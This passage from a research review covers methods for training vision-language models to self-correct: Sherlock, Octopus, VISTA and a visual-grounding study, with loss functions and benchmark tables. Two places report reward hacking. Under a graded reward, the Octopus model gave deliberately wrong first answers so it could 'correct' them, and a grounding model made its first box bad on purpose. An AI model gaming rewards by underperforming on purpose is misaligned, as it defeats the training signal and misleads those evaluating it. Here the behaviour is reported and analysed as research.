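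The choice of questions also affects whether a vision-language model learns to use the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on Geometry3K, the dataset Yue and colleagues used, but replaced every training image with a plain grey one. When tested with real images, the model still achieved 78% of the gain from training with real images, so most of that gain didn't depend on learning from the pictures.

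For comparison, Ye and colleagues built scenes of labelled points and asked for, say, the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the model had to find the point in the image. Training on these scenes raised accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on new scenes with more points than any in training. On scenes where the base model had failed to identify the right point, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 62.9%. Training on grey images gave essentially no gain. They didn't report pass@k, so the base model might have solved many of these scenes with more attempts. But the improvement is large, and it carried over to kinds of question not in the training data.

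## Sherlock and Octopus: training a model to revise its own answers

Cheng and colleagues trained R3V to correct wrong attempts, but they didn't have the finished model correct anything at test time. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) asked existing models to correct their answers and found that they were bad at it. Their training method, also called Sherlock, makes an 11-billion-parameter Llama model better at revising its answers, and the last stage of training needs no answer key. They released the work in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year.

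### Can existing models correct themselves?

Ding and Zhang began with two models that already wrote long rationales. LLaVA-CoT was trained on GPT-4o's text, and VL-Rethinker was trained with GRPO, plus some extra training meant to make it reflect on its reasoning. For each question, a text-only model picked an influential step in the first half of the rationale and changed a number or phrase in it. The vision-language model then continued from the altered step.

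One example in their instructions concerns an equilateral triangle with sides $4x$, $6x-1$ and $2x+1$. The altered version changes the last two sides to $9x-7$ and $2x-1$. Setting any two of the original sides equal gives $x=0.5$, but setting $4x$ equal to each altered side gives 1.4 and −0.5. A model could therefore notice the error from the algebra, without looking at the triangle again.

The models usually continued without correcting the altered step, and accuracy fell to around 25%, about what guessing would achieve. On 1,000 MathVista questions, a word such as "wait", "however" or "check" followed the altered step in 104 of LLaVA-CoT's responses and 94 of VL-Rethinker's. Of those responses, 27.9% and 63.8% respectively reached the right answer, so the models visibly recovered on about 29 and 60 questions. Searching for particular words will miss silent corrections, but overall accuracy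 was too low for there to have been many.

Asking for a revision didn't help either. Ding and Zhang had each model reread and improve its whole response, or gave it a critique written by another model, and accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Over eight benchmarks, three rounds of revision took LLaVA-CoT from 63.2 to 63.0 and Mulberry, a similar model, from 63.9 to 63.8. A third model, LlamaV-o1, dropped from 63.4 to 48.2, which Ding and Zhang attribute to a revision prompt unlike anything in its training.

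A drop that large may have little to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that changing the prompt reversed the apparent effect of revision in a test on text-only models. The first prompt often cut responses short, so many revisions contained no readable answer and counted as wrong, which made revising seem harmful. With the prompt repaired, revising seemed helpful because it gave the model a second chance to produce a readable answer.

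Models also struggle to recognise their own good answers. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning on 754 geometry questions. For four of the five, a majority vote among four attempts scored higher than letting the model choose the best one. The smaller VLAA-Thinker, with 3 billion parameters, scored 44.2% with a single attempt, 46.4% with a vote and 27.5% when it chose for itself. Hiding the image while the model chose raised that last score to 31.6%. This also helped the larger VLAA-Thinker, but it slightly lowered the scores of the other three models.

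Checking an answer about an image often means looking at the image again, and long rationales seem to hinder this. Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, found that models' attention to the image drops rapidly as their responses get longer. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, had GPT-4.1 label the points in rationales where a model expressed doubt. Doubts about the reasoning peaked around the middle of the rationale, while doubts about what the image showed declined steadily. When the researchers covered important parts of the image, the models expressed more doubt but still rarely declined to answer.

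Some successful corrections don't use the image at all. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that recovers from false reasoning by arguing that a kite usually flies high, so it is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. In *OPD-Aha* (2026), however, the words after a moment of reflection depended less on the preceding text and, after a short delay, more on the image. Reflection can therefore make a model rely more on the image, but in the test with altered steps, reflection began only about a tenth of the time.

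### Fine-tuning on answers and corrections together

Ding and Zhang trained the model to revise whole responses because a prompt can reliably trigger this, whereas nobody can force a model to output "wait" at the right moment. Their first stage uses two sets of 10,000 examples with full rationales from the LLaVA-CoT dataset.

They fine-tune the base model on the first set to get a temporary model, which then answers the questions in the second set. Each of its responses becomes the worse version $y_l$, and the rationale from the dataset becomes the better version $y_w$. With $c$ for the instruction to revise, they then train a fresh copy of the base model with

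$$\mathcal{L}_{1}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,I) + \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid y_l,c,x,I)\right].$$

The first term trains the model to answer directly, and the second trains it to turn the worse response into the better one. The second term has the same form as R3V's self-refine loss, but the better response comes from the dataset instead of the model. Ding and Zhang assume that the temporary model's response is the worse one and don't check its answer.

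### Revising only the faulty ending

A flawed response often starts well. Training the model to rewrite all of it would teach the model to change steps that were fine, so the second stage trains only on the part after a chosen point.

For each of the 10,000 examples in the first set, Ding and Zhang cut the response at one of four points, chosen at random. The points follow the parts of a LLaVA-CoT response, so the cut keeps nothing, the summary, the summary and caption, or everything up to the middle of the reasoning. The model then writes a new ending, given the image with random noise added. The response with the new ending is $y_l$, and the original response is $y_w$.

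The earlier the cut and the heavier the noise, the worse the response should be. This gives Ding and Zhang some control over the gap in quality without grading any text. But a model can still answer correctly from a noisy image, and the loss would then penalize a good ending.

To write the loss compactly, split each response into a beginning and an ending, so that $y_w=(b_w,e_w)$ and $y_l=(b_l,e_l)$. For a response $y$ placed in the revision prompt, define the margin

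$$M(y)=\beta\sum_{b\in\{b_w,b_l\}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w\mid b,y,c,x,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w\mid b,y,c,x,I)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l\mid b,y,c,x,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l\mid b,y,c,x,I)}\right].$$

The margin grows as the better ending becomes more likely relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. Adding up both beginnings means that the better ending should win whichever way the response started. The self-correction loss is then

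$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-M(y_l))^2+(1-M(y_w))^2\right].$$

The first term has $y_l$ in the prompt, and it rewards fixing a bad response and penalizes repeating it. The second term has $y_w$ in the prompt, and it rewards keeping a good response unchanged and penalizes making it worse. R3V's self-refine task had no examples that started from a good response.

The full loss for this stage adds DPO on direct answers, with a weight of 0.25. DPO keeps pushing the two outputs apart with ever weaker force, whereas the squared loss has a fixed target, a margin of 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model must move to reach it. Ding and Zhang vary it from pair to pair:

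$$\beta(i,n,\epsilon)=\frac{1}{4\left(0.5+(i/n)^{0.5+\epsilon/2}\right)}.$$

Here $i$ is the position of the cut, $n=4$ is the number of possible cuts and $\epsilon$ is the noise level, between 0 and 1. In this stage the two responses share a beginning, so the target is reached when the likelihood of the better ending, relative to the worse one, has risen by a certain factor from its starting value. That factor is about 4.5 for the earliest cut with the most noise, where $\beta$ is 0.33, and about 20 for the latest cut, where $\beta$ is 0.17 at any noise level. Training therefore changes the model less on pairs with an obvious difference and more on pairs with a subtle one. Ding and Zhang found that varying $\beta$ gave better results than keeping it fixed.

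### Building pairs without an answer key

The third stage has two rounds, each with 5,000 questions from the same dataset but without their answers or rationales. The model answers each question and then revises its response three times, giving $y^1$, $y^2$, $y^3$ and $y^4$. If all three revisions reach the same answer, $y^4$ becomes the preferred response. Otherwise, the question is dropped. For the rejected response, the model keeps the beginning of $y^1$ and writes a new ending from a noisy image. Training uses the same loss as before.

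Agreement replaces the answer key here, but it is a weak substitute because the revisions aren't independent. The model reads each one before writing the next, so a model that copied its last answer would pass every time. In one example from the paper, the first response and the next two revisions all wrongly call the text on a slide grey. The rejected response offers more protection, since noise probably makes it worse than $y^4$ even when $y^4$ is wrong. The pair then trains the model more to read the image carefully than to find the right answer.

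In the paper's opening example, a revision corrects a wrong answer. The image is an optical illusion with two circles of the same size, and the question is whether the left one is smaller. The first response describes the circles as identical, but then compares one of them with the whole right half of the image and concludes "Yes". The revised response also says that the sizes match, and answers "No".

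### What Sherlock gained, and from whom

The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100. All the models started from the same Llama model.

| Model | Annotated examples | Direct | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 58.7 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 20,000 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 100,000 | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 175,000 | 63.4 | 48.2 |
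| Mulberry | 260,000 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Sherlock, fine-tuning stage | 10,000 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Sherlock, preference stage | 20,000 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Sherlock, first online round | 20,000 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Sherlock, second online round | 20,000 | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Sherlock is the only one of these models that gets better when it revises. Its first online round raised the direct score by 0.7 points and the second by only 0.2, which could easily be noise. The benefit of revising rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 points over the two rounds, so the rounds mostly improved the first answer.

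Almost all of Sherlock's 0.9-point advantage over LLaVA-CoT in direct answers comes from AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, where Sherlock scored 89.6 and LLaVA-CoT 82.9. On the other seven benchmarks, Sherlock averages 60.5, LLaVA-CoT 60.4 and Mulberry 60.7. The AI2D gap isn't good evidence for training on corrections, since plain fine-tuning on 20,000 examples reached 88.3 there. Sherlock's lead is clearer after it revises its answers, which raises its average on the other seven benchmarks to 61.8.

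After fine-tuning, Sherlock's first answers scored 52.0 on the mathematics benchmark MathVista, and the later training stages did not change that score. Revising the answers raised it to 54.0, well below Mulberry's 61.9.

LLaVA-CoT used five times as many annotated examples as Sherlock, but plain fine-tuning on 20,000 of them came within 1.2 points of LLaVA-CoT's score. Most of the extra examples therefore added little.

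GPT-4o wrote the rationales in all 20,000 examples. For the *LLaVA-CoT* dataset, it received each image and question along with the correct answer, and was told to reach that answer. A second prompt then filtered out refusals and mismatches. Sherlock's first two stages thus rely on both a teacher and an answer key, and only the online rounds use neither. The final model scores 5.4 points higher than the base model. Plain fine-tuning on GPT-4o's text accounts for 3.3 of those points, Sherlock's way of using the same text adds 1.2, and the online rounds, in which the model's own revisions refine a skill it learned from GPT-4o, add 0.9.

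Revising takes extra computation, so a fair comparison is with a method that uses that computation for more attempts. A majority vote among eight attempts averaged 65.1, just below the 65.4 that Sherlock reached with one answer and three revisions. Ding and Zhang report that revising took half as long, which is a stronger argument for revision than the small difference in scores.

### Octopus: making successful corrections less rare

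Sherlock learns self-correction from pairs made before each round of training. In February 2026, the same lab at Purdue University published Octopus, a method that works inside reinforcement learning instead (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*). The name is short for "correction-specific rollouts", where a rollout is an attempt sampled during training. The model writes a first response, a marker and a second response in one pass, and only the second answer counts.

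Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model few chances to learn to correct its own answers. When Ding and colleagues added the word "Wait" after the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an existing reasoning model, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 0.3% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 0.2%. Even when a model was prompted to correct itself throughout training, successful corrections stayed below 1%. At 1%, a group of eight attempts would contain a successful correction only about 8% of the time, so the model mostly learns to repeat its first answer.

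A group of attempts at the same question often includes both right and wrong ones, which can be combined to make corrections. Octopus takes eight attempts, each with a first and a second response, and pairs every first response with every second one, which gives 64 combinations. If four attempts are right both times and four are wrong both times, no attempt contains a correction, but 16 of the combinations have a wrong response followed by a right one.

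Octopus keeps the eight original attempts and adds eight combinations, aiming for equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. In this example it would add four successful corrections and four combinations that end in a wrong answer. It gets 16 training examples but only has to write eight, which matters because writing attempts takes a large part of the training time.

The second response has to make sense after a first response it wasn't written for, so a warm-up on 10,000 examples trains the model to solve the problem again from the beginning in its second response. As a result, a recombined example shows a right solution after a wrong one, but not where the wrong one failed. The model may therefore learn to try again carefully more than to find its mistake.

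Sometimes the trained model does find its mistake. In one example, it was asked in how many years a line on a chart was above 4%. It read the value for 2010 as 4.1% but didn't count that year. It recounted, missed 2010 again and answered 5. In its second response, it counted 2010, noted that it had missed that year earlier, and answered 6.

### Why Octopus hides part of the response from training

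Rewarding only the final answer did not teach the model to correct itself, since it could get the same reward by answering correctly the first time. Accuracy before and after the marker stayed almost identical. Ding and colleagues then tried a graded reward from earlier work: 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

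After about 200 training steps, the model began to exploit the difference between 0.75 and 1. In one problem, it had to find AB, given that AC is 25 and the ratio of AB to AC is 2 to 5. In its first rationale, the model correctly found 10 and named option B, but it gave D as its answer. In its second response, it "corrected" the answer to B and received the full reward. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning got worse.

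Octopus avoids this by masking, which means leaving some tokens out of the update. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, it masks the first response, so the graded reward acts only on the second. The first response stays in the model's context, but training does not reinforce making it worse. A penalty also keeps the first responses close to those of the starting model.

The second stage also trains the first response, but only in examples where both answers are right or both are wrong. When the first is wrong and the second is right, the first response stays masked, because the example earns a high reward and training on all of it would make the wrong first response more likely.

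### Results and sources of supervision

Ding and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and averaged scores over seven benchmarks. They mainly compared their method with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits each update according to the probability of the whole response instead of each token.

| Training | Attempts written per question | Average | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.2 | – |
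| Warm-up only | – | 63.4 | – |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.6 | 753 |
| GSPO | 16 | 70.7 | 1,323 |
| Octopus, no recombination | 8 | 67.4 | – |
| Octopus, random recombination | 8 | 68.6 | – |
| Octopus, without the first stage | 8 | 69.8 | – |
| Octopus | 8 | 71.7 | 958 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced most of the 9.5-point gain over the starting model, since GSPO with 16 attempts gains 8.5 points. Octopus gains one point more and takes 28% less time per step. Its advantage is more on general questions than on mathematics. It leads GSPO by 2.5 points on the general questions of MMStar, but by 0.1 on one of the three mathematics benchmarks, and it ties on another. The choice of combinations also matters, as random ones gave 68.6, so the extra examples alone explain little of the gain.

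The model was more accurate after the marker than before it, and forcing further corrections at test time raised accuracy again. Part of the first increase may be due to the length of the first response. On MathVista, Octopus used 1,063 tokens for both responses together, while GSPO used 1,041 for one, so Octopus's first response is probably much shorter than an ordinary rationale and may be less accurate as a result.

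Octopus also did better than GSPO when both had many attempts. On MMStar, its lead grew from 2.5 points with one attempt to 4.6 with 32, whereas Liu and colleagues saw a narrowing in M-STAR. But MMStar is multiple choice, so with 32 attempts some of the right answers will be guesses.

Octopus and Sherlock depend on outside supervision differently. Octopus needs an answer key throughout reinforcement learning, and a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, wrote the second responses for its warm-up after seeing the first response and the correct answer. Ding and colleagues also tried a warm-up written entirely by the 8-billion-parameter model, but that model's outputs became less varied and it earned lower rewards in the training that followed. The warm-up raised the average by only 1.2 points, so the larger model's main contribution was a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

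### A grounding test in which revision made answers worse

Tripathy and Krishnan (June 2026) reported in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* that a similar idea failed on a different task, visual grounding. In this task, a model reads a description such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left" and draws a box around the matching part of the image. The usual score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, and a box counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5.

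Their model, Qwen3-VL-4B, predicts a box, sees it drawn in red on the image and revises it, then does the same once more. Training used 2,400 examples. For the warm-up, Tripathy and Krishnan took the model's own imperfect boxes and moved them step by step towards the true ones, while a teacher model wrote an explanation for each step. They then applied GRPO, with a reward based mainly on the last box. (An earlier attempt used randomly shifted true boxes as the starting points, and the model learned to make its first box bad on purpose, much as the graded reward led Octopus to give false first answers.)

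On 505 test images, the untrained model found 79.6% of the objects with a single box. After training, the best of the model's three boxes was right 82.0% of the time. An earlier version of the paper presented this as a success for revision, but picking the best box requires knowing the true one, and the best of the three can never score below the first. Tripathy and Krishnan therefore rescored the same boxes under rules that a real user could apply.

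| Box used as the answer | After warm-up | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Last | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| First one that barely moves from the one before | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| The one the model is most confident in | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Best, chosen with the true box | 82.0 | 82.0 |

The best usable rule was to never revise. GRPO reduced the harm from revising, but mostly by making the model change its bounding boxes less. In one case, the first two boxes matched the object almost perfectly and the last one missed it completely.

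Without any training, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 17.0% when the model was prompted to revise its answers. More than half of that drop occurred before any revision, since the first answer was right only 41.4% of the time under the longer prompt. As in *The Calibration Floor*, much of the apparent failure to self-correct came from a change of format.

The trained model could barely tell its good boxes from its bad ones. When asked whether a box was correct, it gave "yes" an average probability of about 0.40, although most of the boxes were right, and its confidence had a correlation of only about 0.22 with box quality. It also made little use of the drawing. When Tripathy and Krishnan replaced the red box with the true one before a revision, the average overlap with the true box was only 0.01 higher than after an ordinary revision. This test is a little harsh, because the prompt still contained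 the model's earlier text, whose coordinates contradicted the picture.

The criticism of scoring doesn't apply to Sherlock or Octopus, because neither result depends on using the answer key to choose a response. Sherlock's 65.4 comes from always taking the third revision, and Octopus is scored on its final answer. Their gains from revision are modest, but a user would get them in practice.

The tasks also differ. Jin and colleagues found that writing out reasoning raised mathematics scores by 6.1% on average but lowered grounding scores by 4.6%. A model that revisits a geometry problem can find a contradiction in the text, but it has no calculation to check when its answer is a bounding box. Tripathy and Krishnan also tested only one small model with two revisions.

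Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. The grounding model's reward depended on the last box, with no extra credit for improving on the first. Ding and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer didn't teach the model to correct itself in their setting either, and they solved the problem by recombining attempts and using masking. Nobody has yet tried those two changes on grounding.

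Tripathy and Krishnan expect more from a separate model that checks the boxes, and Sherlock's results on MathVista offer some support for this. When an outside verifier decided whether Sherlock should stop revising, and supplied a critique if not, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.9% and computation fell from 13.2 GPU hours to 8.7.

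## VISTA: reusing failed attempts, and a test against a 32-billion-parameter teacher

Sherlock and Octopus train a model to revise its answers. VISTA (Vision-Aware Self-Improvement Training) uses a similar kind of revision to create training data, cutting a failed attempt off where the reasoning seems to go wrong and having the model write a new ending. Zhong and colleagues released it in May 2026, and the paper appeared at ICML that year. They also retested STaR, ReST-EM and R3V on models from 2025 and compared them with distillation from Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

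Most of the experiments use three datasets. SLAKE has 1,681 training and 355 test questions about medical images, and VQA-Rad has 940 and 251 about radiology images. Both contain only closed questions, many of them yes-or-no. The version of Geometry3K used has 2,101 training and 601 test questions without answer options, so lucky guesses are rare.

The warm-up needs no teacher. The base model sees a few worked examples and makes several attempts at each training question. One rationale per question, chosen from those that reach the correct answer, goes into a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples. Zhong and colleagues measure all their gains against the resulting "seed" model. Every later round uses the answer key to sort the attempts into correct and incorrect.

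### Two weaknesses of the answer filter

Qwen2.5-VL-3B attempted each question ten times and got more than 40% of the Geometry3K questions wrong every time. When Zhong and colleagues split the questions into four equal groups by number of right attempts, the easiest groups supplied most of the training data. This is partly a result of how the questions were grouped, because questions with more right attempts supply more rationales. The 40% figure is better evidence of imbalance, because those questions supply no rationales.

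The other weakness concerns attention, the weights a model places on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In 100 VQA-Rad examples, image tokens made up the largest part of the input but got less than 20% of the attention in most layers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this low attention produces rationales that describe things missing from the image and still end in the right answer. However, they measured attention only at the first output token, which in their format is probably part of the marker that opens the reasoning. The model can write that marker without using the image.

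*Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about models that learn from agreement among their own answers, since answers can agree without depending on the image. But an experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that ordinary self-training can reduce this neglect of the image. On hard questions, Qwen2-VL-7B at first did about equally well with and without the image. After filtered fine-tuning, it did much better with the image than without it, and when rationales for hard questions were repeated, the advantage reached 18.8 points.

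### Restarting a failed attempt from the middle

Zhong and colleagues call their repair prefix resampling. It relies on earlier findings that failed rationales often start well and go wrong later. For each wrong attempt, the procedure is:

1. Change the prompt so that the question comes before the image instead of after it, and place the old rationale after this new prompt.
2. Run the current model over the text once, and list the five tokens it considers most likely at each position of the rationale.
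3. Find the first token in the rationale that is not among the five. This is the "critical token".
4. Replace it with the model's most likely token and delete everything after it.
5. Restore the original prompt, and have the model finish the shortened rationale three times.
6. Keep the endings that match the answer key.

Suppose a rationale correctly reads the two short sides of a right triangle as 6 and 8, then says that the third side is their "difference". If "difference" is no longer among the model's five most likely words when the question comes first, the model keeps the earlier text, including the readings of 6 and 8, replaces "difference" with its top-ranked word, and continues from there. The method uses the answer key only to check the new endings, not to find where to cut.

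The procedure also generates more new endings for harder questions. A question the model failed ten times gets 30, while one it failed twice gets six. Guo and colleagues' best resampling method restarts from the middle of correct rationales instead, so it can't help with a question the model has never solved.

Among questions with no correct attempt in ten, prefix resampling found at least one rationale with a correct answer for more than 80% in SLAKE and VQA-Rad and for 37% in Geometry3K. The medical figures are less impressive than they look because repeated guessing can also produce a correct answer. If each new ending had a 5% chance of matching the answer key, 30 independent endings would include a match 79% of the time, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has a much higher chance than 5%. The answer key may also be wrong for some of these questions, in which case the procedure keeps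 resampling until the model produces a rationale for the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this risk in LLaVA-Reasoner's preference training by leaving out questions the model almost never solved.

The Geometry3K result is more convincing because the model has to produce the answer itself. More than 300 training questions that would have been missing now have a rationale, and the average number of correct rationales per question rose from 2.4 to 4.4. Based on how the procedure works, this took about 23 new endings per question, of which roughly one in eleven was right.

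Zhong and colleagues compared prefix resampling with two other ways of collecting rationales for hard questions: making more ordinary attempts, and using the known answer to guide the model. With similar amounts of training data, prefix resampling worked best on both tasks they tried.

They also varied how the critical token is found. After one round with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, swapping the image and question gave 80.85% on SLAKE and 74.10% on VQA-Rad. Masking part of the input gave 78.31% and 70.12%, and adding noise gave 78.87% and 70.52%. They didn't test the original prompt unchanged. It might find many of the same tokens, because the model samples its attempts with a good deal of randomness and so sometimes picks an unlikely token.

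### Scoring attention to the image

VISTA's second part removes correct-answer rationales that seem to neglect the image. Let $A(o,v)$ be the attention that output token $o$ places on input token $v$ in the model's middle layer. Adding this up over the whole rationale and answer gives the total attention on the image,

$$\lambda_{\text{vis}}=\sum_{o}\sum_{v\in\text{image}}A(o,v),$$

and the same sum over the system prompt and the user's instruction gives $\lambda_{\text{sys}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{ins}}$. For the $k$-th correct rationale to a question, the image's share and the final score are

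$$S_k=\frac{\lambda_{\text{vis}}}{\lambda_{\text{sys}}+\lambda_{\text{vis}}+\lambda_{\text{ins}}},\qquad \text{VAS}_k=\frac{S_k-\text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}.$$

VISTA takes the mean and standard deviation over the correct rationales for the same question. It drops every rationale with a vision-aware attention score (VAS) below $\tau=-0.5$.

For example, if five rationales have image shares of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, their scores are about −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and the filter discards the first two. It would discard the same two if every share were 0.4 higher, so it can't detect when all the rationales for a question make little use of the image, or when none do. Also, when a hard question has exactly two correct rationales with different shares, the filter always discards the one with the lower share, even though finding it may have taken a lot of prefix resampling.

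To test the score, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for invented content or contradictions in VQA-Rad rationales that had reached the correct answer. The 586 rationales it flagged averaged −0.20, and 586 others averaged 0.31, a modest difference. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold would remove about 38% of the flagged rationales and 21% of the others.

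The score still affects what the model learns. When Zhong and colleagues trained on only the lowest-scoring rationale for each question, accuracy on SLAKE collapsed and the model made more mistakes on optical illusions. Two other measures, based on the model's uncertainty and on how much its internal predictions changed between layers, were less useful for choosing rationales. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2026) filters with captions instead of attention.

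### The older methods on newer models

The table gives average accuracy on SLAKE, VQA-Rad and Geometry3K. The number of training examples is an average over tasks and models. All the iterative methods except STaR make ten attempts per question in each round. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes 30 attempts per question in one pass, the same total as three of those rounds.

| Training | Examples | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
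|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 1,000 | 52.21 | 62.20 |
| Distilled from Qwen3-VL-32B | 1,300 | 62.68 | 64.60 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 25,500 | 59.35 | 66.00 |
| STaR, round 3 | 1,100 | 60.13 | 63.68 |
| ReST-EM, round 3 | 10,700 | 62.56 | 66.25 |
| R3V, round 2 | 18,800 | 63.18 | 66.74 |
| R3V, round 3 | 18,700 | 61.17 | 66.76 |
| VISTA, round 1 | 7,700 | 62.41 | 66.44 |
| VISTA, round 3 | 8,300 | 65.87 | 68.87 |

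R3V still beats STaR, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. ReST-EM is the better comparison here, though, because it makes as many attempts as R3V but discards the wrong ones. After three rounds, R3V is 1.4 points behind ReST-EM on the smaller model and 0.5 ahead on the larger. Training the models to correct and compare wrong attempts therefore did not reliably help, and it nearly doubled the training time.

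Most of R3V's fall from 63.18 to 61.17 comes from 12 of the 251 questions in VQA-Rad's test set. The standard error of each average in the table is about 1.3 points, so the fall could be due to chance rather than overtraining.

Repeating the rounds helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. With the same number of attempts, ReST-EM beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 3.2 points on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.3 points on the 7-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with R3V's ablations, which suggest that new rounds matter most when the first attempts are poor.

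VISTA leads ReST-EM by 3.3 and 2.6 points. Zhong and colleagues also ran one round on Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. Across these three models, VISTA averaged 65.30, R3V 63.15 and STaR 60.56. A lead on five models is unlikely to be luck, but it may be slightly inflated because Zhong and colleagues seem to have chosen settings such as the threshold using the same test questions.

VISTA takes longer than ReST-EM to collect data, but shorter training makes up for nearly all of the extra time. For the smaller model on SLAKE, VISTA took 12.0 minutes to collect data and 17.2 to train, for a total of 29.2. ReST-EM took 2.3 minutes to collect data and 26.2 to train, for a total of 28.6. R3V took 53.0 minutes in total.

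### Against the 32-billion-parameter teacher

VISTA's average score was higher than the distilled model's by 3.2 points on the smaller model and 4.3 on the larger. ReST-EM and R3V also beat the distilled model on the larger model. Judging by these averages, the distilled model is not the upper bound for self-training that Zhong and colleagues describe.

The result depends heavily on the task. The first three tasks in the next table had three rounds of self-training, and the last two had one. The ScienceQA subset contains questions above grade 6 that include images, and the ChartQA subset contains human-written questions with numerical answers.

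| Task | Model | Seed | Distilled | STaR | R3V | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 3B | 67.04 | 81.97 | 80.28 | 81.41 | 84.23 |
| SLAKE | 7B | 79.15 | 82.25 | 84.23 | 87.32 | 87.89 |
| VQA-Rad | 3B | 64.14 | 68.13 | 69.32 | 69.32 | 76.10 |
| VQA-Rad | 7B | 70.52 | 70.12 | 69.72 | 75.70 | 77.29 |
| Geometry3K | 3B | 25.46 | 37.94 | 30.78 | 32.78 | 37.27 |
| Geometry3K | 7B | 36.94 | 41.43 | 37.10 | 37.27 | 41.43 |
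| ScienceQA | 3B | 74.66 | 82.00 | 77.49 | 80.81 | 82.29 |
| ScienceQA | 7B | 81.55 | 85.49 | 84.39 | 86.83 | 87.58 |
| ChartQA | 3B | 60.82 | 65.98 | 61.18 | 61.31 | 62.09 |
| ChartQA | 7B | 72.32 | 75.34 | 72.46 | 73.10 | 73.68 |

VISTA's advantage comes mainly from the medical questions. On VQA-Rad it leads the distilled model by 8.0 and 7.2 points. On Geometry3K the distilled model is ahead by four questions out of 601 at the smaller size and ties with VISTA at the larger. The other three models show the same pattern, with the distilled version ahead on geometry by 1.2 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 1.3 for InternVL3-2B, and tied with VISTA for InternVL3-8B. No other self-training method in the table comes within four points of the distilled model on Geometry3K.

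The teacher's advantage is clearest on ChartQA, where its rationales added 5.2 points to the smaller model, compared with 1.3 from one round of VISTA. M-STAR also did little for questions about figures, so models may gain little from their own attempts at chart questions. The teacher's advantage can't come from improving the part of the network that first processes the image, because Zhong and colleagues froze it in every run.

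However, the comparison used unequal amounts of training data. The distilled set averaged 1,300 rationales, fewer than one per question, while the later self-generated sets averaged about 8,000 to 19,000. All models trained for three passes over their data, so the self-trained ones made many more updates. In a fair test, the teacher would also have written ten rationales per question.

STaR's training set is the closest in size to the teacher's, with about 1,100 examples in the third round. STaR scored 2.6 points below the teacher on the smaller model and 0.9 below on the larger. The two were within two points of each other on the medical questions, but the teacher led by 7.2 and 4.3 points on geometry. So with similar amounts of data, the teacher's rationales were much better for geometry but no better for medical images, where self-training did better by supplying many rationales per question.

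One plausible reason is that a general-purpose teacher is better than its student at geometry but not much better at interpreting medical images. Zhong and colleagues don't report the teacher's own scores, but *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored 73.24% on SLAKE without further training. That paper's version of the test may differ, but every self-trained 3-billion-parameter model in the table scored above 80%.

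Huang and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on a teacher's rationales with reinforcement learning, using the same 115,000 or so medical image questions. The teacher, GPT-4o, supplied a rationale for every question, but these again worked poorly as training data for medical images. Fine-tuning on them lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over six medical tests from 53.50% to 50.72%, while GRPO, which used only the answer key, gave 53.66%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 49.14% to 50.16% with the rationales and to 52.28% with GRPO.

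In the same experiments, GRPO on medical exam questions without images gave the best averages for both models (53.19% and 54.88%) and raised the smaller model's VQA-Rad score from 62.01% to 71.08%. The model improved this much on a radiology test without practising on radiology images, which makes it harder to say what the medical gains consist of.

### Preference pairs and GRPO

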